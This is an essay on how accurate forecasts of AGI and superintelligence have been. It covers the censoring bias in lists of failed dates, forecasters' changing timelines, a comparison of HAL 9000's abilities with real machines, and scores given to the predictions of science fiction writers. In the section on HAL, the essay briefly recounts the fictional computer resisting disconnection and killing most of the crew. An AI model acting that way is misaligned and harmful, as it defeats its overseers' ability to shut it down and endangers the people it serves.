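# Optimism and error in forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, from 2001: A Space Odyssey to 2026

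## What an optimistic forecast is and how one can be judged

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, novelists and company leaders have predicted when machines would think as well as people do, or far better. Many of those dates have passed. The most famous is 2001, the year in which the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) placed its talking computer, HAL 9000. People usually conclude that the dates forecast for new technology, especially thinking machines, are too early.

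The claim has several versions. Energy experts joke that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander describes the AI equivalent, Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested a similar "folk theorem" that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, encountered the argument that because the field has over-hyped itself before, today's forecast dates are probably too early as well.

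Some people close to the early work thought the opposite. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative", in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints. He reasoned that people extrapolate along a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. A count of missed dates is not enough to decide between Shannon's view and the fusion joke.

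### Early dates and good outcomes

An "optimistic" forecaster may be someone who expects things to turn out well or someone who expects them soon, and a forecast can easily be optimistic in one sense but not the other. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulate forecasters who predict when a product will break down. They name the one whose dates are too late OptimisticOmar and the one whose dates are too soon PessimisticPenny, because a breakdown is bad news. In talk about AI the labels are usually reversed, so a person who expects machines to wipe out humanity in three years is said to have an optimistic timeline.

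Only the sense of "optimistic" that concerns dates bears on accuracy. In that sense, a forecast is optimistic if the event happens later than predicted, whether the forecaster hopes for it or fears it.

### The event

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that matches a competent professional at everything falls short of this standard, and so does one that beats every living mathematician but cannot run a business. Good thought such a machine was more likely than not to be built before 2000. He also argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people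 can, and those could design better ones still. He called this process an "intelligence explosion".

Human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, is a machine that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can. It is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and forecasters define it in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of researchers often use "high-level machine intelligence" instead, which has to outperform people at every task. A machine could meet the RAND definition years before it met the one used in surveys.

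Forecasters who answer the same question may be predicting different events. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on AI timelines, compares two scientists' answers to an interviewer who asked about machines roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as a person, while Nils Nilsson took it to mean one that could do around 80% of human jobs. Collections of forecasts can further obscure such differences. To make 95 predictions comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single date for human-level AI. If a predictor had given a date only for superintelligence, or only for some partial AI, he used that date unchanged.

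In December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. But their abilities remain uneven. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that exceeds people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Whether today's systems amount to AGI depends on the definition used. No system far surpasses the best people at all intellectual work, so superintelligence in Good's sense has not arrived.

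### What a date means

The forecast horizon is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it names. The error is the date named minus the date of the event. Suppose someone in 1970 names 1990 and the event comes in 2030. The horizon is 20 years and the error is −40 years, an early error. If the forecaster had named 2050, the error would have been +20 years, a late error.

That arithmetic needs a single date, but most careful forecasters have a spread of probabilities in mind. AI Impacts notes that one person "predicts" the year by which AI is more likely than not, and another the year by which it seems almost certain. The two summaries that cause the most trouble are the modal year, which is the single most likely year, and the median date, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. If a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 10% each to 2028, 2029 and 2030, and 5% to 2031,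 and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades and "never", the modal year is 2027 and the median is the end of 2031. Forecasts of AI often have this lopsided shape, because the event can come only a little sooner than the next few years but could come much later.

The press has confused the mode of a forecast with its median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far outstrips people within a few years. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was a modal year, meaning the single most likely one. When the scenario came out, the median date for AGI was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030. The Washington Post compared that median with the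 old mode, which made the delay look about a year longer than it was.

A forecast that gives a probability below 100% is also hard to refute. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 also gives an 80% chance that it won't, so its failure to arrive would not refute the forecast. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2016) made the general point when a reader asked whether a 99% forecast of an election is wrong if the other candidate wins. He answered that "very probably not" does not imply that the thing is false.

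Such claims can still be tested in bulk. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about twenty of every hundred events given a 20% chance happen. One can also score each claim by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event does not happen, both a 20% forecast and a 90% forecast were in a sense too high, but the first gets a penalty of 0.04 and the second gets 0.81.

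### Why failed dates all err in one direction

If eleven forecasters name dates ten years apart, from 1980 to 2080, and the event comes in 2030, they have done very well as a group, because the middle date is exactly right and the early errors cancel the late ones. But someone judging the same group at the end of 2026 would not yet know that the event comes in 2030.

| Dates named | Status at the end of 2026 | Error, once the event comes in 2030 |
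|---|---|---|
| 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010, 2020 | Failed | 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 years early |
| 2030 | Open | None |
| 2040, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080 | Open | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years late |

Five forecasts have failed, all because they were too early. A historian who collected them would find only optimistic errors, even though the whole group of forecasts had no bias. The five late errors are just as large, but all five stay hidden until 2030.

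Statisticians call this condition censoring, meaning that some outcomes in a record are unknown because the event has not happened yet. Until the event happens, a forecast date can fail only by passing, which makes it too early. A list of failed dates for something that has not happened can therefore contain only early errors. Suppose all eleven dates were thirty years later, so that they ran from 2010 to 2110 and the typical forecaster was thirty years too late. Yet the only two dates to have failed by the end of 2026 would both have been too early.

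Censoring also makes short-range forecasts overrepresented among the failures. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives a hypothetical example in which people make forecasts for thirty years, equally divided between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead, and someone reviews them in 2010. If one forecast of each length was made in 1980, 1990 and 2000, then by the end of 2010 all three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year forecasts therefore make up half the failures but only a third of all the forecasts.

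In a much-repeated finding, Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions, of which 15 had already failed, and the horizons of those 15 looked much like the horizons of the rest. They inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts rejects this inference because failures over-represent short and old forecasts, so a close match between the failures and the whole set would suggest that newer forecasts differ from older ones. The same paper also found that experts' predictions look like those of non-experts. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. Sarma and colleagues were still quoting the two findings together in 2026.

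A more sophisticated score does not remove the difficulty. Taggart and colleagues, who work at Australia's weather bureau, deal daily with censoring, where observation ends before the event's date is known. Their flood model forecasts 168 hours ahead, and if the river stays below the danger mark throughout, the flood's date remains unknown. They show that forecasters can still be ranked fairly by scoring only the time before the cut-off. The method works for full probability forecasts and for medians, but not for averages, because an average depends on how late the late cases are, and a censored record does not contain that information. But the ranking is fair over many cases, including some in which the river floods, and superintelligence is a single case. Until it arrives, any such score will rank first whoever gave it the least probability, and anyone who called it impossible will have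 a perfect score.

### Scoring what has resolved and counting what has not

One way around this problem is to score forecasts of smaller events, such as a machine's first win at a particular game or a pass mark in a particular examination. There are many such events, and a good number have happened. Forecasts that were too late are as visible as those that were too early. Armstrong and Sotala urged assessing the partial predictions that some forecasters make about steps toward AI. Alexander graded researchers' 2016 forecasts of such milestones and found that some were too early and others too late.

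Milestones need careful selection too. Suppose a grader in 2023 counts only the milestones that machines have reached. A forecast of 2026 for something that happened in 2022 counts as too late, but a forecast of 2020 for something still undone is left out. This biases the count towards forecasts that were too late, while a list of failed dates has the opposite bias. A fair rule counts a forecast as soon as its date has passed or the event has happened.

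A good record on milestones is a less certain guide to how well someone can forecast superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named test by 2025 but poorly calibrated on when machines will reach human level. They still recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. An earlier research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), asked forecasters to rate open questions in the field. They rated how effective long-term AI forecasting can be as a highly important question, but the least feasible to answer.

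The other remedy is to count the open forecasts along with the failed ones. In the example, five of eleven dates had expired by the end of 2026, so it is still unclear whether the group was too optimistic. If six had expired, the group's median date would have been too early, whatever happened later. The forecasts compared must be of similar age, because one made last year has had little chance to fail. Most of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were recent, so the 80 still open in 2012 are only weak evidence that the forecasters were right. But according to AI Impacts, all six predictions from before 1980 in a version of the same collection had horizons under thirty years, so all had expired by 2010. This is evidence that early forecasts were too optimistic, though it comes from only six statements, and a larger survey of computer scientists from the same period gave later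 dates.

A full count also has to include people who predicted that AI would not arrive by a given date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* reports that an early version of the collection recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor. Other late forecasts are never published. If ten authors write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, but those who expect it later may have no reason to. AI Impacts estimates, from a rough comparison of public statements with surveys, that such publication habits shift the median date by less than a decade. So the common claim may well be partly right about published forecasts, though a list of failed dates could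 not show why.

Forecasters also revise forecasts that are still open. According to AI Futures Project's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2027 from late 2022, and the end of 2030 in January 2026. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward his median for a narrower milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The count should include each of these forecasts under the date on which he made it, and all of them are still open in December 2026.

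## HAL 9000 and the year 2001

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. He talks with the two astronauts who are awake, beats one of them at chess, reads their lips when they discuss disconnecting him, and kills four of the five people aboard. He is closer to human-level AI than to superintelligence in Good's sense, since he plans so poorly that the surviving astronaut defeats him. The director Stanley Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke meant him to be a believable machine for the year 2001, and computer scientists have compared him with real machines ever since.

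### How Kubrick and Clarke arrived at HAL

The project began in March 1964, when Kubrick wrote to Clarke about making "the proverbial 'really good' science-fiction movie", in a letter reproduced in Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert*. Both men wanted the technology to be right. They consulted scientists at universities, in industry and at NASA, and most of their departures from physics were deliberate, according to the computer scientist David Stork's introduction to *HAL's Legacy* (1997), a book of essays in which researchers compare HAL with real computers. For example, they let the stars drift past the ship because a correct, motionless background made it seem to stand still. IBM also helped. Clarke, quoted by Gizmodo, was embarrassed when people noticed that each letter of "HAL" comes one place before "IBM" in the alphabet, and he insisted that this was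 a coincidence. Kubrick planned to open the film with interviews in which 21 scientists gave their predictions, but he cut them for length, according to *Kubrick's Lost 2001 Talking Head Prologue* (2005).

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, advised Kubrick on computers. In a tribute written after Minsky's death, Stork recalls that Kubrick asked Minsky countless questions about what computers might do and look like 33 years later. Minsky also visited the set in Borehamwood, England. The work may have been brief, since Minsky remembered "about three days" of it in the interview *I created part of "2001"*. Accounts of what he expected differ. Stork remembers him expecting rapid progress towards machines that could see, speak and reason, and a disputed 1970 quotation in *Life* magazine attributes to him a prediction that machines would reach average human intelligence within eight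 years. But in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001: A Space Odyssey"*, Minsky recalled doubting that talking machines would understand much of what they were saying.

MacTutor, an archive of mathematicians' lives, confirms that I. J. Good also advised Kubrick. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he travelled to Hollywood for this in 1967, which is doubtful because Kubrick was making the film in England. Good was one of the scientists interviewed for the lost opening. Decades later he stood by his suggestion that computers might have personalities, and joked in an article reposted by Kubrick Articles (2017) that his "Windows 98 computer tells lies".

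Clarke used both men's names to explain how HAL came to think, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. In the novel, as summarised in *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001), scientists of the 1980s learn to generate neural networks automatically and to grow artificial brains much as a human brain develops. Today's AI systems are also neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so Clarke was roughly right about the method but about three decades early.

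HAL gives his birth date as 12 January 1992 in the film, but Clarke's novel has 12 January 1997. *2001 Double Take* (Garfinkel, 1997) supposes that Kubrick wanted HAL to be nearly nine when he died, to make the death more moving, while Clarke thought it foolish to send a nine-year-old computer on such an important mission. The Los Angeles Times' *2001 Is Near, but ‘Hal’ Is Not* suggests that someone misread the script. Under either explanation, the two dates don't reflect different estimates of how fast AI would advance.

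### HAL's abilities, one by one

In his introduction to *HAL's Legacy*, Stork listed speech, hardware, planning and chess as areas in which computers had matched or passed HAL, although he also described how badly they still spoke and planned. Four years later, in *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001*, Stork (2001) still counted chess and hardware as successes and added graphics, but he counted speech and planning as failures, along with language, vision, lip-reading and common sense. Computers had not got worse at speech or planning in those four years. Whether a machine matches HAL depends on how much of HAL's skill one requires, so any date for the match is rough.

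**Chess.** In 1968 the best chess program was about as strong as an average tournament player. Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, explains in his chapter of *HAL's Legacy* that researchers then expected machines to play as people do, by reasoning about moves and recognising patterns. HAL plays that way, and even sets a trap that suits his opponent's weaknesses. Real programs improved quickly only after programmers gave up this approach in the 1970s and had them search huge numbers of positions. When Campbell wrote, Deep Blue had won one game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. He thought strong players would always have a chance until computers could reason. In May 1997, a few months after the book came out, an improved Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov. In 2026 a chess program on a phone can beat any human player.

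**Speech.** The actor Douglas Rain recorded HAL's voice in a day and a half. Speech synthesizers of the 1990s could manage single words and short phrases but sounded mechanical when they read whole sentences. Joseph Olive, who led speech synthesis research at Bell Labs, described stress and intonation as the remaining problems, and Stork concluded that a convincing machine would have to understand what it was saying. Garfinkel predicted that convincing synthetic speech would take five years, but it took about twenty. In 2016 Google DeepMind's WaveNet, a neural network that generates sound waves directly, greatly improved synthetic speech, and by 2018 listeners rated the best synthetic sentences almost as highly as recordings of people. Such systems learned intonation from recordings, with little of the understanding that Stork had thought necessary. In 2026 synthetic voices often pass for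 human ones.

**Speech recognition.** In 1991 the Christian Science Monitor's *Baby Steps for Speech Recognition* called catching up with the film by 2001 "probably a pipe dream". By the mid-1990s a program could recognise sixty thousand words from a stranger's voice, but only if the speaker paused between them. Ray Kurzweil, whose company sold such a program, played it the film's soundtrack for his chapter of *HAL's Legacy*, and it correctly recognised several of the astronaut Dave Bowman's short replies. Kurzweil correctly expected dictation without pauses by about 1998, and he dictated part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that way at around a hundred words a minute. He also expected telephones that translate between languages to be common in the 2000s, which was years too early.

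Ordinary conversation remained much harder to transcribe than careful dictation. Soon after 2001 Doug Lenat, the founder of the AI company Cycorp, told IT World Canada that the success rate was not much better than in 1972. In 2016 a system built by Microsoft researchers matched professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. In 2026 ordinary phones transcribe speech as people talk, though noise and overlapping voices still cause mistakes.

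Clarke thought HAL's lip-reading was the film's one implausible scene and did not want it included. According to Garfinkel, he doubted that a computer would ever read lips, because he thought the image of a speaker's face held too little information. Kubrick insisted on the scene for dramatic effect. Stork, who built lip-reading systems, told Wurth in *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality* that he had asked a professional lip-reader to follow the astronauts' conversation and she could not. His own programs mostly used the image of the speaker's face to help interpret sound recordings from noisy rooms.

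In 2016 researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind trained a neural network to read lips using BBC television. It read nearly half the words correctly in test clips, while a professional lip-reader managed about one in eight. By 2022 the best systems could read more than four in five words in recorded talks. Clarke's technical objection to HAL's lip-reading was wrong, though Kubrick, who was thinking of his plot, put the ability about twenty years too early.

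**Vision.** Programs of the 1990s could follow people around a room or pick a face out of a few hundred photographs, but each did only one task. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University told Garfinkel that he could probably write a program to spot one particular helmet, but that recognising helmets in general was far harder. In *HAL's Legacy* Stork suspected that describing an arbitrary scene, such as a railway station at rush hour, would be one of the last mental tasks computers would do well. Neural networks improved rapidly at recognising objects from 2012, and by 2023 the public could give a chatbot almost any photograph and get a sensible description. The same systems work with video in 2026. Stork had the order wrong, since machines learned to describe scenes before they could do a day's office work.

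**Conversation.** The AI researcher Roger Schank thought a computer of the 1990s could handle HAL's dialogues without trickery. *Review of HAL's Legacy* (Hubbard, 1997) describes his proposal to combine specialist programs, each with a store of knowledge and stories about its own subject. Garfinkel found that talking to Schank's systems felt like conversing with a videodisc player. Lenat was trying to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand, such as "Once you are dead, you stay dead." In 1983 he thought the program would need ten years of this before it could learn English by itself. In 1997 he hoped it would reach that point in 2001, and just after 2001 he expected a HAL in five to ten years.

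Minsky would say only that something like HAL was between four and four hundred years away. Garfinkel's estimate for machine understanding was narrower, 10 to 30 years from 1997, and it proved correct. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had learned language and a good deal of common sense from text. By 2026 people were holding spoken conversations with such systems on almost any subject.

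**Planning.** In the film, HAL plans a route, a repair and the murder of several crew members. Research programs of the 1990s struggled to plan how to stack blocks in a simplified world, according to *HAL's Legacy*, where Stork adds that HAL was not particularly good at planning. AI agents began to carry out useful multi-step projects around 2025, and in 2026 they often finish day-long software tasks. Most of this success is in work done on a computer, where a program can test its plan and undo mistakes, whereas HAL had to plan for a ship and its crew.

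**Running a ship.** Garfinkel points out that computers guided the two Voyager probes to the outer planets from the late 1970s. In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe for part of a test. It planned activities and diagnosed simulated faults, but HAL is responsible for a crew's lives for months. The reliability expert Ravishankar Iyer argued in *HAL's Legacy* that engineers could make hardware dependable enough for such a mission, though methods for software were weaker. As of 2026, no crewed spacecraft relies on one AI system the way HAL's ship does.

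| Ability | Approximate date machines reached HAL's level | Compared with 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | 4 years before |
| Speech recognition | 2016 | 15 years after |
| Speech | 2018 | 17 years after |
| Lip-reading | 2022 | 21 years after |
| Conversation | 2022 | 21 years after |
| Vision | 2023 | 22 years after |
| Planning, on computers | 2025 | 24 years after |
| Running a crewed ship | Open | At least 25 years after |

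The typical ability came about twenty years late, though several of these dates could reasonably be moved by a few years. Asking only whether HAL exists would miss this, because the answer is still "no" in 2026, as it was in 2001.

A complete HAL also could not exist until the last of its abilities arrived. Suppose Kubrick and Clarke had forecast eight abilities without bias, so that each had an even chance of arriving by 2001. If the eight were independent, the chance of having all of them by then would be 1 in 256. The real abilities are not independent. Garfinkel expected everything else to follow once computers had true understanding, and conversation, general vision and planning did arrive close together. The real chance was therefore higher than 1 in 256, but still below one half. Someone who dates a complete machine by when each part seems likely will tend to predict it too early.

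### Jupiter, hibernation and small computers

The film was much further off about spaceflight than about computers. It shows a huge space station, routine commercial flights, bases on the Moon and a crewed mission to Jupiter. As of December 2026, nobody has travelled beyond the neighbourhood of the Moon. Three of the crew spend the voyage in hibernation, which doctors still cannot induce in people. In *Learning about the Future from 2001*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram expects that someone will eventually find a clever trick for it, and that the timing will look like an accident of history.

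Kubrick and Clarke underestimated progress in small computers. Nobody in the film owns a personal computer. The astronauts take notes with pens on clipboards, and a photographer on the Moon uses a film camera. HAL is the size of a school bus. The closest thing to a modern device is a flat screen on which the astronauts watch a broadcast at breakfast. Wolfram points out that in 1968 there were only a few thousand computers in the world, each weighing a large fraction of a ton, and almost nobody imagined carrying one around. By 2001, laptops and pocket organisers were common.

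The film's omission of personal computers counts as pessimism about technology, but a list of its failed dates would not include it because the film gives no date for them.

### Novella's rule

In *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* (2022), the neurologist and podcaster Steven Novella uses the film to illustrate his argument that people overestimate short-term progress and underestimate long-term progress. He says they picture "the future" as a single period in which every expected advance has already happened, even if it is only twenty years away, and forget the dead ends that slow a technology down. They underestimate long-term progress partly for Shannon's reason, that progress is often exponential, and partly because they fail to foresee transformative inventions.

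Novella names the Jupiter mission, the hibernating crew and HAL, and judges all three "at least fifty to a hundred years premature". Counting from 2001, that puts a real HAL no earlier than about 2051 to 2101. He also offers a remedy, which is to double or even triple the estimated time. Applied to a forecast made in 1968, it gives these dates:

| Original date | Years after 1968 | Doubled | Tripled |
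|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, HAL's birth in the film | 24 | 2016 | 2040 |
| 1997, HAL's birth in the novel | 29 | 2026 | 2055 |
| 2001, the voyage | 33 | 2034 | 2067 |

The rule does better than the judgement. The middle date in the list of HAL's abilities is 2022, 54 years after 1968. That is 2.25 times the wait until 1992, about 1.9 times the wait until 1997, and about 1.6 times the wait until 2001. Doubling any of these waits is a decent correction for the typical ability, while tripling overshoots by 18 to 45 years. A complete HAL does not yet exist, but all the doubled and tripled dates from 2034 onwards are still possible for it.

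Novella's judgement that HAL was at least fifty years premature now looks too pessimistic. His book came out about two months before ChatGPT, and within three years machines had matched HAL in most of the abilities that had seemed furthest away. His estimate is still defensible on a strict reading, since no machine combines all of HAL's abilities with HAL's responsibilities, and Novella wrote of a "fully artificially intelligent computer", which may require more than matching HAL's performance. But his estimate implies that HAL will arrive in 2051 at the earliest, another 25 years away, although most of its parts already exist. His estimate has held up much better for crewed travel to Jupiter and for hibernation, and he had no good reason to give all three technologies the same delay.

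The rule also fails badly in some cases. Doubling the wait for HAL's chess moves the date from 2001 to 2034, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The rule cannot correct Clarke's doubt about lip-reading either, since doubling "never" changes nothing. Because it only lengthens forecasts, it can improve forecasts that are too early but worsens those that are too late. To use it, one has to know beforehand which error a forecaster is likely to make, and HAL's case includes both.

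Novella's broader claim avoids this problem only because it is vague. He says people expect too much in the short term, which he treats as twenty or thirty years, and too little in the long term, but he doesn't say when the long term begins. HAL was 24 to 33 years away when the film came out, so if HAL had arrived early, one could have called the forecast an underestimate of the long term.

### Whether the date was a forecast

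Stork reports that Clarke preferred to call the film's technology "visions" rather than predictions, and in his introduction to the novel Clarke reminded readers that it was "only a work of fiction". The year 2001 suited the story whatever Clarke believed about computers. It was near enough for the audience to imagine living in it, with companies they knew, such as Pan Am and Hilton, and the start of a new millennium fitted a plot about the next stage of human evolution. According to Dr. Dobb's, Clarke had predicted in a 1962 non-fiction book that machines more intelligent than people would arrive in the later part of the twenty-first century, though that is a higher standard than matching HAL.

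Garfinkel writes that Kubrick and Clarke made HAL as advanced as they thought a computer could plausibly be in 2001. That is a claim about the future, but a weaker one than a median forecast, because someone who gave HAL a one-in-ten chance of existing by 2001 could honestly have made the same film. Treated as a median, the film's date looks about twenty years too early for the typical ability, but much of that error disappears if the date marks the limit of what seemed possible.

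HAL also cannot be used to judge how common forecasting errors were, because people remember him partly for having missed his date. The film has its date in its title and the novel gives his exact birthday, so 1997 and 2001 brought lectures, parties and articles that compared him with the computers of the day. A film set in an unnamed future would have had no such anniversary, however poor its guesses. HAL is still evidence that well-informed people could be wrong by decades in an early forecast.

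HAL is better evidence about scientific opinion in the 1960s. The reviewer Danny Yee (1997), in *HAL's Legacy*, argues that HAL's late arrival reflects the failed predictions of AI researchers more than any mistake by Kubrick or Clarke. The choice of advisers supports him, since one of them, Good, had already published a forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000. The film is therefore not independent evidence, and counting both HAL and Good's forecast as failed predictions partly counts the same opinion twice.

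## How well science fiction writers and futurists dated new technologies

Scoring all of a person's predictions by the same rule, including the dull and forgotten ones, is a fairer test than looking at one famous miss like HAL. For Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser searched for studies that do this and found only a few, all with serious limitations.

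### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, graded hundreds of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study. He writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He remembered that critics call these three the "Big Three" of science fiction, and chose them without searching further.

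Arb's staff collected 475 files of the writers' essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and left out their novels. They found predictions by searching for typical wording and by reading. Contractors helped to mark each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, with near misses counted as ambiguous. The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers five dollars for each entry they persuaded it to change. Karnofsky's summary covers the predictions made at least thirty years ahead whose dates have passed.

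| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

These figures are weaker evidence about dating than they seem, because most of the predictions had no dates. Where a writer gave no date, Arb generally assumed the average horizon of that writer's dated predictions. Even when a writer gave a date, the assessment sometimes used a different one. Clarke said in 1964 that people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London, "perhaps only fifty years from now". Karnofsky lists this as a correct prediction for 2000, when it was still hard, rather than for about 2014, when it was ordinary.

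The marks also don't separate a forecast that was too early from one that will never come true. Clarke wrote in 1949 that there would be robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983. NASA landed its first rover there in 1997, and by 2021 American and Chinese machines were working at several sites. Clarke was decades too early, but he gets the same mark as someone who predicted antigravity. The marks hardly show when a forecast was too late, because a prediction that something will arrive by 2000 is right whether it arrives in 1999 or 1965.

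Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy and culture. Leaving out the ambiguous cases, Asimov was right on 11 of 15 purely technological predictions, but on only 12 of the other 37. Clarke was right on 51% of his technological predictions and 40% of the rest, and Heinlein on 41% and 19%. Scientific American's *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964* similarly concluded that technology was relatively easy to foresee, unlike human nature.

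Karnofsky concluded that the record looks "fine". He found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, since many of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as the absence of time travel. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) was slightly less positive, concluding that the writers "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either". Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had answered that nobody can forecast so far ahead. In response, he reasoned that if writers guessing casually were right almost half the time, careful forecasts of AI deserve to be considered.

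Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for judging whether almost half is a good score. Two other studies that Muehlhauser found reported accuracy of 76% and 37%, but those numbers mean little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Arb tried to measure difficulty on a scale from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). The graders had to guess in 2022 how surprising a claim would have seemed in 1950, and they knew how it had turned out. Clarke scored 58% on the predictions they rated difficult and 45% on the others, although harder predictions should come true less often. That may be chance, since only 24 of the difficult predictions were clear cases, or the graders may have rated a prediction as more difficult once they knew it had come true.

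### Asimov's list for 2014

Asimov's best-known predictions all come from one newspaper article and are all for 2014, which makes their timing easier to judge. The article, *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964), appeared in the New York Times and discussed the 1964 World's Fair before imagining a future one. The table sorts some of his predictions by what had happened by December 2026.

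| Asimov's prediction for 2014 | Result |
|---|---|
| Telephone screens show callers, documents and books | Right |
| Only uncrewed craft have landed on Mars, but a crewed trip is in preparation | Right |
| Robots exist but are neither common nor very good | Right |
| Engineers are working hard on cars that drive themselves | Right |
| Life expectancy reaches 85 in some places | About 5 years early |
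| A large, clumsy robot housemaid can tidy and clean | About 10 years early |
| People live in colonies on the Moon | Never, so far |
| Ground vehicles travel a foot or two above the road | Never, so far |
| Household appliances run on radioactive batteries | Never, so far |
| Underground houses are common | Never, so far |
| Automation leaves people idle and bored | Never, so far |

Of Asimov's predictions, his cautious one about robots has held up best. Gizmodo's *50 years ago, Isaac Asimov predicted what 2014 would look like* calls it "dead-on". But the reasoning behind it was shaky because he overrated the computers of 1964. In the passage that The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet* (2014) reprints, he marvels at an IBM computer translating Russian into English and asks what such clever machines might do in fifty years. In 1966, a US government committee found that machine translation was slower,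 less accurate and more expensive than human translation.

The robot housemaid is harder to grade. Asimov said only that IBM "may have" one on show. In 2014 a few laboratory robots could fold towels, very slowly, but none could tidy an ordinary house. In 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid housekeeper that still needed a remote human operator for difficult chores. The prediction could be counted as right in 2014 or as still wrong now, depending on how strictly it is graded.

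Two of the failures had little to do with timing. The 1964 fair had a windowless underground house, and hovercraft had been running since 1959, but few people wanted to live underground or commute by hovercraft. Novella's advice to double the estimated wait would not help here, because a longer wait does not create demand.

Asimov thought automation would leave people so bored that psychiatry would be the most important branch of medicine and "work" the most glorious word in the language. Open Culture (2013) quotes these predictions and says he "got it right", which shows how generous informal verdicts can be. Most adults of working age still had jobs in 2014 and still do in 2026. If machines eventually take over most work, this prediction will have been early.

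Asimov also dated at least one change too late. He expected the world population to be 6.5 billion in 2014, but it passed that number in about 2005.

### Luu's stricter marks

The software engineer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. To avoid hand-picking them, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He graded the predictions himself, taking each as written, discarding those too vague to be proved wrong, and counting near misses as wrong. Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first part of a 1997 book, and the business writer Patrick Dixon did best with 10%. Luu found no correct predictions among those he could judge from the designer Buckminster Fuller and the physicist Gerard O'Neill. O'Neill had expected many space colonies by about 2010.

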